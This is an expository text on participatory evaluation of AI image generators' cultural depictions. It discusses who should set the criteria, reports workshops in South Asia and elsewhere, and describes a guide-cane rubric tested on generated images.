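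People can agree on a broad value but disagree about what it means in practice. Friedman and colleagues hold that some values are universal but take different forms in different cultures, and that these differences show when the values are made concrete. People everywhere would probably approve of "Show people with dignity," but they could still disagree about whether a picture of a blind man begging in Nairobi is undignified or honest.

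Value-sensitive design leaves most of these decisions with the design team. A company could follow every step, learn that blind people find the wooden walking stick misleading, and release the model unchanged because a correction would cost too much. Friedman and colleagues recognize that differences in power make it hard for some stakeholders to contribute, and recommend borrowing techniques from participatory design.

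### Degrees of participation

Participation can mean anything from answering a survey to running the project. The best-known ranking of these degrees comes from city planning in the United States. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) describes eight rungs, ordered by how much power citizens gain. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, are not participation. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein called degrees of tokenism. Arnstein considered consultation by itself a "sham" because a survey or public hearing doesn't assure citizens that anyone will act on what they say. Placation lets citizens advise but leaves the decision with those who already hold power. Citizens first gain real power through partnership, which lets them negotiate, and they gain more through delegated power and then citizen control.

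*Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) uses a shorter scale that Delgado and colleagues drew up for AI projects. The examples in the last column apply it to pictures of guide canes.

| Mode | What participants do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | State their preferences | Blind people rate images, and the developer uses the ratings as it likes |
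| Inclusion | Discuss particular design choices | Blind people and the developer's staff discuss what a picture must show |
| Collaboration | Help create the options | They write the criteria together and choose which objects to test |
| Ownership | Shape the whole process | An organization of blind people decides whether to run an evaluation, and how |

Most work on culture in AI ranks low on this scale. Van Liemt and colleagues' survey in 13 countries was consultation. The experts behind IndQA had more influence, but OpenAI chose them and decided which of their questions to keep.

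Arnstein's ladder measures who has power, so it is a good guide to whether a developer may claim that a community made a decision, but a weaker guide to whether the decision was right. An organization in full control can still write a vague rubric, and a survey, which is low on the ladder, can reveal that a picture shows the wrong kind of cane. More participation also takes more of people's time, and some would rather answer one good question than sit on a committee.

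### Three roles for a rater

Many people take part in AI evaluation as raters, and the same task can give them very different standing. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), which appeared at the FAccT conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, sets out three roles for raters who compare a chatbot's answers so that developers can train it.

Raters act as an extension of the developer when they apply its judgment to cases it has no time to consider. The right answer is then whatever the developer would have said, and the developer may overrule them freely. Coyne's main example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, a chatbot model. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were training it toward their own preferences, and they screened out most raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

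Raters provide evidence when they know something the developer does not. They may know a fact, such as whether a cane is long enough to find a curb, or they may show what their community prefers. The developer still makes the decision, though ignoring this evidence would be irrational.

Raters have authority when their decision gives the developer a reason to act even if the developer disagrees. Coyne argues that one person does not have this authority just by being a rater. The raters should be a random or representative group, which Coyne compares to a small legislature, and the developer must usually have agreed to let the group decide.

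The raters' role affects how a developer should run the work. Raters who supply facts should have the relevant knowledge, and agreement among them is a good sign. Raters who stand for a population will disagree if the population does, so a developer that drops the dissenters defeats its own purpose. A developer that asks "Does this fit our policy?" is seeking extension, one that asks "Would your community find this offensive?" is seeking evidence, and one that asks "Should the system be able to make this picture?" is seeking a decision. Coyne thinks vague instructions leave raters to guess which question they are answering, and that this may partly explain why they so often disagree.

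Coyne treats whether a tone is culturally appropriate as a question of evidence, since the answer depends on what a community believes. For political controversies, where reasonable people keep disagreeing, Coyne prefers to rely on authority. Cultural depiction involves both kinds of question. Whether blind people in Kenya want to see themselves at work is a question of evidence about their preferences. Whether AI should draw a sacred rite at all looks more like a decision for someone with the standing to make it. Coyne recommends separating such questions and collecting ratings differently for each, which takes more resources than sending every image through one process.

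Another paper at the same conference, *When is data annotation participatory?*, by Gillian Diebold and Guoxiong Tan, is about what raters get to decide. As *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* summarizes it, annotation is participatory when it gives people authority over how to frame the problem, for example by defining the categories. Scoring images on several dimensions that researchers chose does not qualify. On this view, a blind person participates by proposing the question "Could I use this cane?", even without scoring any images, but not by scoring a thousand images for realism.

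This test fits the guide cane well because the main fault of the usual measures is that they omit that question. It also shows that rating and participation can be combined. D'Ignazio, Suárez Val and Suresh (2026) describe a project in which journalists and activists annotated news about gender-related violence in several languages, in repeated workshops where they were treated as collaborators with their own expertise.

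### Local control of a central model

A community may have good criteria but no influence over the company that owns the image generator. Suresh and colleagues argue that this is likely with foundation models, general-purpose models that other developers adapt to many uses. They describe a "participatory ceiling" on how far affected communities can shape such a model directly. Companies have little incentive to share control, and partnerships with advocacy groups may expose them to criticism or regulation. Also, because the model is so general, participants tend to get abstract questions, such as whether respect matters more than clarity. A high-school teacher could say far more about a tutoring program in a particular classroom.

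Suresh and colleagues therefore propose moving much of the participation to two layers built on top of the model. The lower layer, the subfloor, serves a whole field, such as health care or journalism. It holds shared data, adapted models, audits and rules. A nonprofit, a union or a local government could own it. The upper layer, the surface, covers a single use of the model. In one example, patient groups pool recordings of accents and dialects that medical transcription software handles badly. They use the recordings to adapt and audit a shared model, and each clinic then considers whether to use the tool at all.

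Blindness organizations could do something similar for images by jointly maintaining criteria and photographs for canes, braille devices and guide dogs. A textbook publisher could adopt these and add a requirement that its pictures suit the country where the book is sold. It could then reject images that fail these criteria, even if the company behind the generator did nothing.

The proposal is plausible but largely untried, and its three detailed examples are hypothetical. Local control would reduce a community's dependence on the base model's owner but not end it. An adapted model inherits the base model's faults. If the generator can't draw a guide cane, a publisher with excellent criteria will reject nearly everything it produces. And a person who asks a popular chatbot for a picture never encounters the publisher's rules. Suresh and colleagues want the base model's owner to respond to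 demands from the layers above, and they suggest that organizations in one field could bargain together, as writers might over the use of their work.

### Developers and scholars

Developers have a claim to set the criteria because the output is theirs. Coyne notes that they have an interest in their reputation, and perhaps in free speech, and that leaving decisions with them makes clear who is responsible for harm. If a developer hands its criteria to an outside panel and the pictures are demeaning, each can blame the other. The developer's claim is strongest on house style, such as whether illustrations look bright or muted.

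The case for letting developers set the criteria is weaker when the criteria concern the content of a culture. A few employees would decide how millions of strangers appear, which Coyne calls a risk of elitism and paternalism. Well-meaning engineers can also make mistakes because they may never have seen, for example, a guide cane.

Scholars can supply much of the missing knowledge. A historian can say which drum belongs in an eighteenth-century procession, and a specialist in disability studies may know how charity posters have portrayed blind people for a century. Questions with factual answers call for such expertise. Scholars are less reliable on how people want to be seen today and on harms they do not experience themselves. Coyne cites the philosophical view that people in a particular social position can often anticipate harms to themselves that outsiders miss. Scholars' criteria could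 also favor temples over everyday places such as bus stops, as IndQA's questions may do. The community did not appoint these scholars and has no way to dismiss them.

### Members and their organizations

Individual members of a community know its life firsthand, and a researcher can reach them quickly. The researcher can also honestly present the members' criteria as evidence from particular people.

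The drawback is that individuals depend on whoever invites them. Johnson and colleagues chose their workshop communities because members of the research team belonged to them, and those members guided the choice of objects. Blind participants could say what a good picture of a guide cane must show, but the researchers had already decided to ask about guide canes. A less careful developer could invite only people likely to approve of its product. After the workshop, ten people who met once have no way to check how their advice was used.

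A community organization can consult its members, keep records, hire a lawyer and return next year when the new model repeats an old mistake. *Measuring Preferred Representation* relies on organizations for this reason. Three organizations, representing people with vision impairments in Kenya and people of short stature in Kenya and the United States, defined how their communities wished to appear in pictures. Their themes, such as education and employment, came from the communities, not the researchers.

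Organizations have interests of their own. A charity that campaigns for jobs has good reason to prefer pictures of blind people in offices, and a member who can't find work may feel that such pictures leave her out. The most active members may be older, more urban or better educated than the rest. Some communities have several organizations that disagree, and others have none. Speakers of Kajkavian, the Croatian variety in Cohere's example, might not know who should represent them. Some peoples have governing bodies with a claim to control data about their people, which puts those bodies in a stronger position than a charity.

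### The public and the state

A random sample of the whole public has an advantage over every other candidate because nobody picked its members for their opinions. Coyne's account of authority depends heavily on this. In Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic asked about 1,000 American adults to vote on rules for a chatbot and suggest their own. A similar panel could reasonably decide whether an image service should vary the people in its pictures when the request leaves this open, since the choice affects everyone who sees the pictures.

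A random panel of the public would be a bad way to write criteria for representing guide canes. If one adult in a thousand uses one, a panel of 1,000 would contain one user on average, and the chance of its containing none would be 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Selecting criteria by how widely people agree on them can make this worse. According to Suresh and colleagues, Anthropic kept the rules that had broad agreement and dropped the more controversial ones. That method would probably exclude a criterion that matters to a small group and means nothing to others. One remedy is to sample randomly from the community itself, which still avoids hand-picking participants, but there is seldom a list of members to sample from.

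Unlike the others, governments can bind every company at once. China is the clearest example of a state setting criteria. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that undermines national unity or promotes ethnic hatred. They must also take steps to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, region, sex, age, occupation or health. A 2024 technical document set out tests based on these rules. For example, a provider needs at least 500 questions that its model should answer, on subjects including Chinese culture, customs and ethnic groups, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them.

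These rules have two strengths that voluntary evaluations lack: they set a pass mark, and their limit on refusals stops companies from avoiding trouble by saying nothing about minorities. But the state also decides which account of a minority is acceptable. The same measures that forbid hatred of Tibetans forbid content that the authorities regard as separatist, and Tibetans who see their history differently have no independent way to change the criteria. China's internet regulator did invite comments on a draft in April 2023 and softened parts of it, which counts as consultation in Arnstein's terms.

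An elected government is easier to replace, but a small community can still lose every vote. That danger is smaller if a law regulates only the procedure. For example, it could require companies to publish their criteria and say who wrote them, without ruling on what a proper wedding or cane looks like.

No candidate is best for every kind of criterion. For the guide cane, it would be sensible for blind people and their organizations to define a good picture, scholars to check historical claims, the developer to set house style, and a public panel to set rules that apply to pictures of everyone. This division is a judgment based on the arguments above, because no experiment has compared criteria from all six candidates.

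### Legitimacy without power

A developer can invite a community to take part, change little and then advertise the result as the community's own. Sloane and colleagues, as summarized by Suresh and colleagues, call this participation-washing. They distinguish three kinds of participation. In participation as work, people supply data or labor. In participation as consultation, developers ask for their views, for example in a single focus group. Participation as justice requires a lasting relationship that benefits both sides, in which the community helps decide whether to build the system at all. Arnstein had made much the same complaint about planners, who used participation without power to claim that they had considered all sides.

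Coyne describes a related danger in which a developer appears to pass responsibility to its raters while keeping control. If a company announces that "the blind community approved these images" after overruling half of that community's advice, blind people get blamed for a decision they did not make.

Participants can also lose control of the criteria without anyone acting in bad faith. In *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) interviewed 18 people who bring participants into machine-learning projects and turn their contributions into something engineers can use. They found that power within the projects was uneven and that what participants said was persistently difficult to fit into the structured formats the software required. For example, a blind participant's story about being mistaken for a hiker may be reduced to the label "cane: white"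 by the time it reaches the engineers.

The objection is a sound criticism of what developers claim, but it does not show that limited participation is worthless. If a one-hour consultation stops a generator from drawing walking sticks, blind people are better off, even though they gained no power. The developer may then say that it consulted blind people and describe what it changed as a result, but it may not say that they approved the model.

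A developer that wants to make a stronger claim needs to commit in advance. It could agree that a community's criteria will stand unless the developer publishes its reasons for departing from them, or that the community may withdraw its name. Coyne points out that organizations sometimes bind themselves this way, as governments do when they set up independent agencies. An outsider can test such an arrangement by looking for a case where the developer and the community disagreed and checking who prevailed.

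### One voice for many people

Some projects let one person speak for a community. In *Measuring Preferred Representation*, a designated lead from each organization rates the images. The paper cites Coyne's authority model in support, but the model supports this approach only loosely, because Coyne bases a rater's authority on membership of a representative group and doubts that a lone rater has any. The paper instead argues that the leads earned their authority by building agreement among members about how the community should appear before they rated anything.

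Critics can object that any spokesperson makes a community look uniform. People who lost their sight at seventy may want different pictures from people who were born blind. Friedman and colleagues warn that a person can belong to several stakeholder groups. A blind woman from Kerala may agree with a blindness organization about canes and with other Keralites about sarees. Neither group's spokesperson will necessarily speak for her as a blind Keralite.

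Replacing a spokesperson with an average of ten members' ratings still hides their disagreement, and nobody has to answer for the result. A spokesperson can at least explain a choice. Workers who disagree about pay still accept a union negotiator who speaks for them, because they appointed the negotiator and can appoint another. The negotiator claims a mandate, which members can give even when they disagree with one another.

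A developer can check whether a community lead has such a mandate. Members should have chosen the lead, or at least had a chance to object, and should be able to replace them. If the developer chose the lead, the arrangement is closer to placation. The mandate should also have limits. A national blindness organization may reasonably decide what counts as a guide cane, because its members probably differ little on that. If asked whether advertisers should show blind people as heroes, it would do better to report the main positions and how many members hold each. Where no organization exists, a developer can learn from individual members, but it should present their views as evidence and make the final decision in its own name.

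## Draw out the criteria in workshops

After deciding whom to ask, a developer has to find out what those people think makes a depiction good. A questionnaire is cheap, but it covers only the features its writer already has in mind. In a workshop, members of a community look at AI outputs together and explain in their own words what is right or wrong with them.

Qadri and colleagues at Google ran workshops of this kind in South Asia and call their approach "thick evaluation". They judge an output's social meaning with people who know the culture, whereas a thin evaluation checks the visible facts in the output, such as the shape of a tower.

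### The workshops in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India

The team worked with a local partner in each country, who helped recruit participants and advised on which social differences mattered there. Religion is one example, since Hindus are the majority in India and a minority in Sri Lanka and Pakistan. Eleven people took part in Sri Lanka, 11 in Pakistan and 15 in India. The participants varied in region, language and gender but not in age or education. Of the 37, 30 were under 35 and 31 had been to university.

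Participants began by writing prompts about their own lives, so they were well placed to judge the resulting pictures. The team asked them to combine an identity with a landmark or event, which produced prompts such as a group of Punjabi women in front of the Wazir Khan Mosque in Lahore. A researcher generated the images and sent each participant a personal collection. Participants looked through their collections alone and commented on whether each picture represented their cultural experience well.

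The researchers did not define "good" or "representation" because they wanted to learn what participants meant by those words. If a form had asked about accuracy, participants would have answered about accuracy. But two people who call a picture good may mean different things, so researchers can't simply add up their verdicts.

The participants then met for about four hours, in person in Sri Lanka and Pakistan and in two online groups in India. They used the images they had already judged to discuss what they wanted from pictures of their culture. Next they rewrote prompts, looked at what an AI model produced and discussed the results. The researchers transcribed the discussions, translated them where necessary and sorted the comments into themes.

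The categories are the researchers' own, though based on what participants said. Under Diebold and Tan's test of who frames the problem, these participants had more influence than raters who fill in a ready-made form, but less than people who name the categories themselves.

### Five dimensions of judgment

Qadri and colleagues found that participants judged pictures in five ways.

| Dimension | What is wrong | Example from the workshops |
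|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | Something with one real form has the wrong form | Participants could not get a correct picture of Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower |
| Missingness | Something people expect to see is absent | Pictures of Sri Lanka, an island, never showed a beach |
| Specificity | The details belong to another group or to a generic version of the culture | Long dresses and hijabs looked Arab to a Pakistani participant |
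| Coherence | The parts do not belong together, or people behave in ways that make no sense there | Women wore jewelry at a press club, where women go to protest |
| Connotation | The picture suggests something unwelcome, even if every detail could be real | All the men in a set of Pakistani pictures had beards |

The same scheme applies to the guide cane. Showing a walking stick instead is incorrect. If a hundred British street scenes include no guide canes, the cane is missing, and a cane of a type used only in another country lacks specificity. A picture of a blind man leaning his whole weight on a guide cane is incoherent. If the cane is accurate but every man who carries one is begging, the problem is the connotation.

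Missingness and connotation often show up only across a batch of images. People wouldn't object to one picture of a bearded man or one of inland Sri Lanka, but they might if every man had a beard or every picture of Sri Lanka left out the coast. An evaluator who scores images one at a time, as CLIPScore does, could pass every picture in a set that the community finds insulting.

The dimensions also require different knowledge. A stranger can check the Lotus Tower against a photograph, but judging whether the jewelry fits takes someone who knows what happens at that press club. Coherence depends on time as well as place. A participant from Punjab objected to a depiction of village women with covered heads because, in her experience, women of her mother's and grandmother's generations covered their heads but women today do not.

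### Does a depiction have a ground truth?

Qadri and colleagues argue that cultural representation has no single "ground truth", the correct answer against which evaluators mark an output. Their argument starts with an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, which the anthropologist Clifford Geertz made famous in *The Interpretation of Cultures* (1973). Two boys rapidly close their right eyes. One has a twitch, and the other is winking at a friend. A third boy closes his to mock the winker, and may have practiced at home in front of a mirror. A camera would record the same movement every time. "He contracted his right eyelid" is a thin description. A thick description includes whether he was twitching, winking, mocking or rehearsing, which an observer can tell only by knowing the people and their conventions.

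In *The work of representation*, the cultural theorist Stuart Hall (2013) distinguishes three accounts of where the meaning of language and images comes from. In the reflective account, meaning already exists in the world and a picture mirrors it. In the intentional account, meaning is whatever the maker wanted to express. Hall concentrates on the constructionist account, in which people construct meaning through language and other signs. If that is right, viewers with different backgrounds can find different meanings in the same picture, and no reference photograph can show which of them is correct.

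In *Computational Hermeneutics*, Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) restate this view for generative AI. They argue that meaning depends on context, that several interpretations can be valid at once, and that interpretations naturally conflict. They compare marking a cultural output right or wrong to asking whether *Anna Karenina* is a better novel than *Jane Eyre*.

The argument is persuasive for some parts of a picture but not all. There is only one Lotus Tower, and a drawing either resembles it or does not. Qadri and colleagues accept this, and want thin checks to continue alongside thick ones. Participants in earlier focus groups that Google held in South Asia drew a similar line. They expected Indira Gandhi and the Badshahi Mosque to be recognizable and a cricket scene to have the right equipment, but they did not think there was one correct picture of a South Asian family.

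Claims about coherence are often factual too, although a photograph won't settle them. Participants who say that women don't wear jewelry at the press club, or that nobody in a Punjabi village covers her head any more, are describing what people do. A survey could check these claims, and the participants could be mistaken, because living in a culture gives a person good evidence about only part of it. In the Pakistani workshop, people from Skardu and Gilgit in the north described their celebrations of Nauroz, which in Skardu include contests where people try to break each other's eggs. A participant from Punjab had never heard of the festival being celebrated in Lahore or Karachi.

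Connotation is the hardest case for ground truth, since no photograph shows that a beard suggests backwardness. Even so, some interpretations are mistaken. Geertz stresses that a wink works because a public code exists, so a friend who takes a twitch for a wink is wrong. Similarly, a researcher could ask a thousand Londoners what a set of pictures of bearded men suggests to them about Pakistan, and their answers would be good evidence of what the pictures convey to Londoners. But whether a model should draw fewer beards depends on how Pakistanis want to appear and how much realism they would give up for it.

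The phrase "no single ground truth" therefore describes the choice of what to show better than it describes everything in the picture. Qadri and colleagues leave it to future research to establish which dimensions suit which kind of evaluation.

### Flattering and realistic pictures

The Pakistani participants disagreed about how they wanted AI to portray their country. Some were tired of seeing South Asia shown as undeveloped and wanted modern scenes. One asked the others whether they expected AI to "wash away our sins" by leaving out the electricity poles, and said he would not want a flattering picture every time. Another thought officials and ambassadors would want whitewashed images, while the people in the room wanted stray cats and poles.

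The participants also argued about clothes. One defended pictures of women in traditional dress, saying they represent the culture rather than a small minority of women. Another replied that every picture showed the same thing, and proposed that one image in four could show a woman from a modern society. His proposal is a useful criterion because it applies to the set of pictures, so both kinds of women can appear. An evaluator who asked only for a score on each picture would have recorded the disagreement and missed the proposed solution.

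A Kashmiri participant asked for pictures of a Kashmiri woman and received women in hijabs. She said that including Muslims can show diversity in Western countries or the rest of India. Muslims are the majority in Kashmir, so the same choice gave her the dominant group again. She wanted to see Muslim women without hijabs and women who were not Muslim. Setting a higher target for variety would not correct this, because if hijabs count as variety, the model would draw more of them. The criterion has to specify whom people in that place usually leave out.

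### The focus groups of 2023

The workshops built on an earlier study, now mainly of historical interest because its image generators are several generations old. For *AI's Regimes of Representation*, Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023) brought together 36 people with knowledge of Pakistan, India or Bangladesh. Participants were grouped by country, and each attended two 90-minute online focus groups. Between the sessions, they suggested prompts. The researchers prepared 120 prompts from these suggestions and used four models to generate images.

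The participants identified three kinds of failure. Sometimes a model did not recognize the subject. When asked for Heer Ranjha, a love story about a couple from rural Punjab, one model drew a lone man who looked like a monarch. At other times a model defaulted to a dominant culture. The prompt "a house of worship" produced American-looking churches, and a prompt about Bangladesh's Language Day produced Hindi text. Models also repeated clichés, such as dusty streets for Peshawar. Unlike the five dimensions of 2025, which describe how people judge, these categories describe what the models did wrong.

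The earlier study also shows how much the criteria depend on who takes part. An Indian academic who is Dalit, a member of the group at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, pointed out that pictures of Dalit daily life showed dirt and hardship but no songs, dances or celebrations. Participants from other castes did not raise this. Bangladeshis and Pakistanis complained that pictures of "South Asian" people looked Indian, a point the Indian groups made less forcefully. If the researchers had invited only Indians from higher castes, they would probably have missed both criteria, however well they ran the discussion.

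Qadri and colleagues described the 2023 study as community-centered rather than participatory, because the researchers decided which images people saw. In 2025, participants could also try prompts and see how a model responded.

### A checklist abandoned

In *Back to the Communities*, Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025) set out to build a benchmark. They reviewed 27 studies and compiled a long list of things that researchers use to stand for culture, such as food, clothing and festivals. They then held three two-hour online workshops with 34 people. Participants generated images in Google's Gemini, added items such as gait and tribal marks to the list, and discussed how to score a picture. Experts in cultural studies warned against a universal test. A good picture for a history book may differ from a good one for a fantasy novel, and assessors need knowledge of the culture that a checklist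 cannot supply. The team dropped the benchmark and kept the list as a source of topics.

They replaced it with a six-step procedure:

1. Each evaluator writes a short statement of their background.
2. The group agrees on the exact prompts.
3. Evaluators write down what they expect a picture to include and leave out.
4. They generate at least three images per prompt.
5. They score every image and explain the scores.
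6. The group discusses the results.

Writing down expectations before seeing a picture is a simple way to catch what is missing, because a striking picture can make people forget what they had hoped to see.

Members of the research team tried this on their own eight countries. Together with 16 outside evaluators, they judged 312 images. In all, the project involved 59 people from 19 countries. The evaluators saw stereotypes in nearly three-quarters of the images and found about half of those demeaning. The Swiss group marked every image of Switzerland as stereotyped and none as demeaning. They explained that the pictures matched an idealized image that Switzerland promotes, partly to attract tourists. The Ugandan group found 60% of their images demeaning. Even pictures of Kampala, the capital, looked rural and poor, and one evaluator feared that such pictures would keep tourists away. A criterion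 that penalized all stereotypes equally would not capture this difference between the two groups' judgments.

Each country had only three or four evaluators, so these percentages describe small groups, not national opinion. Agreement within the groups also varied, averaging 0.53 among the Pakistani evaluators and −0.06, slightly worse than chance, among the Nigerian evaluators. The Pakistani evaluators were all women of similar age. The Nigerian group had two men and one woman, who was the only member still living in Nigeria, and she found pictures demeaning that the men liked. High agreement may therefore mean only that the organizer invited similar people.

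Disagreement can also reveal an error. Some pictures of Swiss people showed them in Bavarian lederhosen. The one German-speaking Swiss evaluator marked these down for coherence, but the French speakers did not notice, so a majority vote would have missed the error.

Kiden and colleagues provide good evidence that a small group can find such problems, but weaker evidence about what ordinary members of a community want. Of the 34 people in the first workshops, 29 described themselves as experts, and the team recruited the outside evaluators by convenience sampling.

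### Running a workshop

An organizer has to decide how much participants should do alone. Working alone keeps confident speakers from swaying people's opinions, while discussion brings out things that one person would miss. A Sri Lankan participant remarked that five people given the same image would each point out something different. The 2025 South Asian workshops put individual judgment before discussion. This seems the best order because it also lets the organizer see who changed their mind. In 2023, the team split larger groups into two rooms for the main activities and accepted anonymous comments on a virtual whiteboard.

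Workshops can use images prepared in advance or generated during the session. Prepared images save time and let every group judge the same material. In the hour-long workshops that led to their guide-cane criteria, Johnson and colleagues also included real photographs, some close to the limit of what participants might accept. But whoever prepares the images controls what people can criticize. The 2023 team changed the prompt "A day in Lahore" to "People spending their day in Lahore" so that participants would not spend their time on pictures of daylight. That was reasonable, but ordinary users write their prompts without a researcher's help.

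Generating images live lets participants test suspicions as they arise. Live images are a poor basis for counting errors, though, because each group sees different images and the software may affect the results. Kiden and colleagues noticed that Gemini's images from similar prompts were often very alike when generated close together in time, even for different users. They suspected that the service was reusing earlier work. Some images also changed slightly when the researchers downloaded them. A sensible plan is to start with a prepared set of images and leave the last hour for live prompting.

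Local facilitators know which differences matter and can work in people's own languages. Language affects who can come; the 2023 study required English, and its researchers acknowledged that their participants may have been largely upper-class and urban. But a facilitator from the community can have too much influence. In the eight-country evaluation, the same team member judged the images, led the discussion with people from their own culture and wrote the summary. Having someone else from the community check the summary would be an inexpensive safeguard.

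Pay varies widely. The 2023 participants each received the local equivalent of $300 for two sessions and a survey. For hour-long workshops, Johnson and colleagues paid £75 in Britain and 500 rupees in India, then worth less than £5, so British participants received about sixteen times as much. Organizers often adjust pay to local wages, but this gap is much wider than the difference in prices between the two countries. A developer that calls participants experts should be ready to explain why it pays some of them so much less than others for the same time.

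Organizers also need to protect participants from offensive material, since an image generator can produce a demeaning picture of someone's own group in front of strangers. This is one reason the 2023 team prepared images in advance. They also told participants that they would not tolerate harassment. However, screening can remove the most hurtful pictures, which may be the ones the developer most needs to hear about. Organizers could record what they remove, describe it in words, and let participants choose whether to discuss it or see it.

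### When people can't say what is wrong

Even in a well-run workshop, people may know that a picture is wrong without being able to say why. In the 2025 workshops, participants in all three countries fell back on phrases such as "there's a vibe" or "there's an energy". Developers can't work out from such a comment what to change, and another rater can't apply it to the next picture.

The feeling may be a reaction to AI rather than to how the images show a culture. A Swiss participant in Kiden and colleagues' workshops found all the images unsettling and "kind of off", but wondered whether she was biased because she knew AI had made them. An organizer could test for this by mixing in real photographs without saying which they are. If the participant finds the photographs unsettling too, her unease is probably about AI and not about a mistake in how Switzerland is shown.

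Changing one thing in a picture at a time can help people say what is wrong with it. One Sri Lankan picture of the Sinhalese new year combined Tamil clothes with lanterns that looked Chinese. If the organizer removes the lanterns and the picture still feels wrong, they can change the clothes next. Comparing two similar pictures can help in the same way, and many people find it easier to say which is better than to describe an ideal.

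Because some reactions will remain unexplained, Kiden and colleagues asked people to rate their satisfaction and emotions as well as the content. These ratings also need careful interpretation, because positive emotion scores can be mistaken for approval. The Irish group laughed at the pints of Guinness in family pictures and gave the pictures fairly positive emotion scores, yet complained that alcohol kept appearing in them.

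### The objection that workshops do not scale

Critics could object that this work is too slow and too local for an industry that releases new models every few months. The 2025 workshops took about 150 hours of participants' time, covered three countries and dealt only with images. Their findings might not hold in countries they didn't cover, such as Nepal.

Qadri and colleagues accept that thick evaluation is hard to scale and generalize, but reply that their findings also show the limits of scale. If what counts as a good picture of a woman differs between Kashmir and the rest of India, a single global score will be wrong somewhere, however many images it covers. They also argue that developers need both thick evaluation and benchmarks.

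The reply is a good argument against relying on one global score, but it is less help to an engineer who has to choose quickly between two versions of a model. Criteria written down in earlier workshops would help, though they lose some of the thickness. The rule "No women in jewelry at the press club" is easy to check, but it leaves out the reason, so anyone applying it would wrongly reject a picture of a wedding party held there.

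The workshops would also cost less than the objection implies. Paying twelve people in each of 195 countries $300 apiece would come to about $700,000. Local partners, translation and analysis would add a good deal, but a large developer could afford the total. The harder problem is that countries are the wrong unit, because twelve Indians could not speak for 28 states, for Dalits and for blind people. Looking more closely always turns up more communities, and no developer can hold a workshop for every one. The groups that a developer's existing tests serve worst, such as guide-cane users, have a strong claim to come first.

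## Turn the criteria into a rubric and test an automated judge

Workshops produce hours of conversation, but developers need a way to score thousands of images. Many write a rubric, which is a list of criteria with a rule for turning them into a score, and have an automated judge apply it to each image. Johnson and colleagues did both with criteria from their workshops and reported the results for every criterion, so readers can see where the rubric or the judge went wrong.

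They worked with ten blind and low-vision people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala, and chose two objects for each group. The UK participants discussed the guide cane and the braille notetaker, an electronic device for writing and reading braille. The Tamil Nadu participants discussed the Pallanguzhi, a board game in which players move shells or seeds between pits, and the Mridangam, a two-headed drum. The Kerala participants discussed the Kasavu saree and the Chundan Vallam, a long racing boat. Only four or five people discussed each Indian object.

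### From remarks to criteria

In the British sessions, the facilitator described a media company that supplies pictures for slide presentations and asked which pictures it should never show. Participants heard a description of each picture, and most had brought a sighted friend or relative who could tell them more. The Indian participants met in groups and judged 16 pictures of each object. Participants also said which features matter most in a picture of the object and why.

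The researchers sorted these remarks into visible features and reasons. For example, a cane's straight handle is a feature, and the fact that mostly sighted people use walking sticks is a reason. The features became criteria that a rater can mark yes or no, and the reasons became the headings above them. Two reasons came up in every group: the object should work, and viewers should be able to tell it from similar things. Tamil participants wanted to see the leather straps along the drum because players use them to tune it. One participant said of the saree, "if it's not white with a gold border, then it's just a saree".

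The researchers left out features that participants thought minor or disagreed about. Some participants accepted red reflective tape on a guide cane and others did not, partly because a red band often signals that the user is deafblind, so the rubric has no criterion for tape. Every remaining criterion has broad support, which makes the rubric easier to defend. But a picture of a deafblind person's cane can pass as an ordinary guide cane, and anyone who objects has no criterion to cite. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that dropping contested features can reproduce dominant views, and they mention alternatives such as further deliberation or measures that allow more than one right answer.

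An image passes only if it meets every criterion. If *cᵢ* is 1 when the image meets criterion *i* and 0 when it does not, then

pass = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *cₙ*

The researchers chose this rule because it is simple and gives the same kind of verdict as the participants did. It is stricter than it looks, because an image with a 95% chance of meeting each of nine unrelated criteria has only about a 63% chance (0.95⁹) of passing. The rule suits faults that ruin the object, such as a cane nobody could use, but it seems harsh for the saree, which fails if the picture doesn't clearly show its pleats.

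### The guide-cane rubric

The guide-cane rubric has seven criteria. The researchers later applied it to 50 new images, ten from each of five image generators, and the last column shows how many met each criterion.

| Reason | Criterion | Images that met it |
|---|---|---|
| A blind person could use it | The cane is not deformed | 82% |
| | The handle is not crooked | 58% |
| | It is a long stick, about five feet | 68% |
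| | At least part of the body is white | 100% |
| | It has a tip at the bottom | 94% |
| Nobody would mistake it for something sighted people use | It is not a wooden walking stick | 100% |
| | It has no decorative stripes, like a candy cane | 80% |

None of the 50 canes was a wooden walking stick, but 42% had a walking stick's crooked handle. The prompts may have improved the color and material, because for three of the five generators the researchers added that a guide cane is also called a white cane and is made of aluminum. An ordinary user who asks those generators only for "a photo of a guide cane" might get worse pictures.

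Of the 50 canes, 20 passed. GPT Image-1, OpenAI's newest generator at the time, drew nine of those 20 in ten attempts, and Flux.1 Dev drew none. Across all six objects, 44 of 300 images passed, and GPT Image-1 made 29 of them. All five generators are now old, so these pass rates are a poor guide to how well current generators would do.

The rubrics have also aged. Participants reacted to pictures from 2024 generators, and some criteria rule out mistakes seen in those pictures. For example, the notetaker rubric forbids devices shaped like manual typewriters, but none of the 50 new notetakers looked like one. Showing people AI images helps them notice errors, but it ties the criteria to one generation of models. A developer should therefore show participants new images from time to time and ask what the rubric leaves out.

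### Rubrics written by AI

Developers often ask an AI model to write the rubric as well, which takes seconds. Johnson and colleagues had GPT-4o write one for each object and compared the results with their own. The saree rubrics were similar, but GPT-4o's allowed silk, while the participants insisted on cotton. The notetaker rubrics differed most. GPT-4o's required a screen "for visual feedback", which is useless to a blind person and missing from many notetakers.

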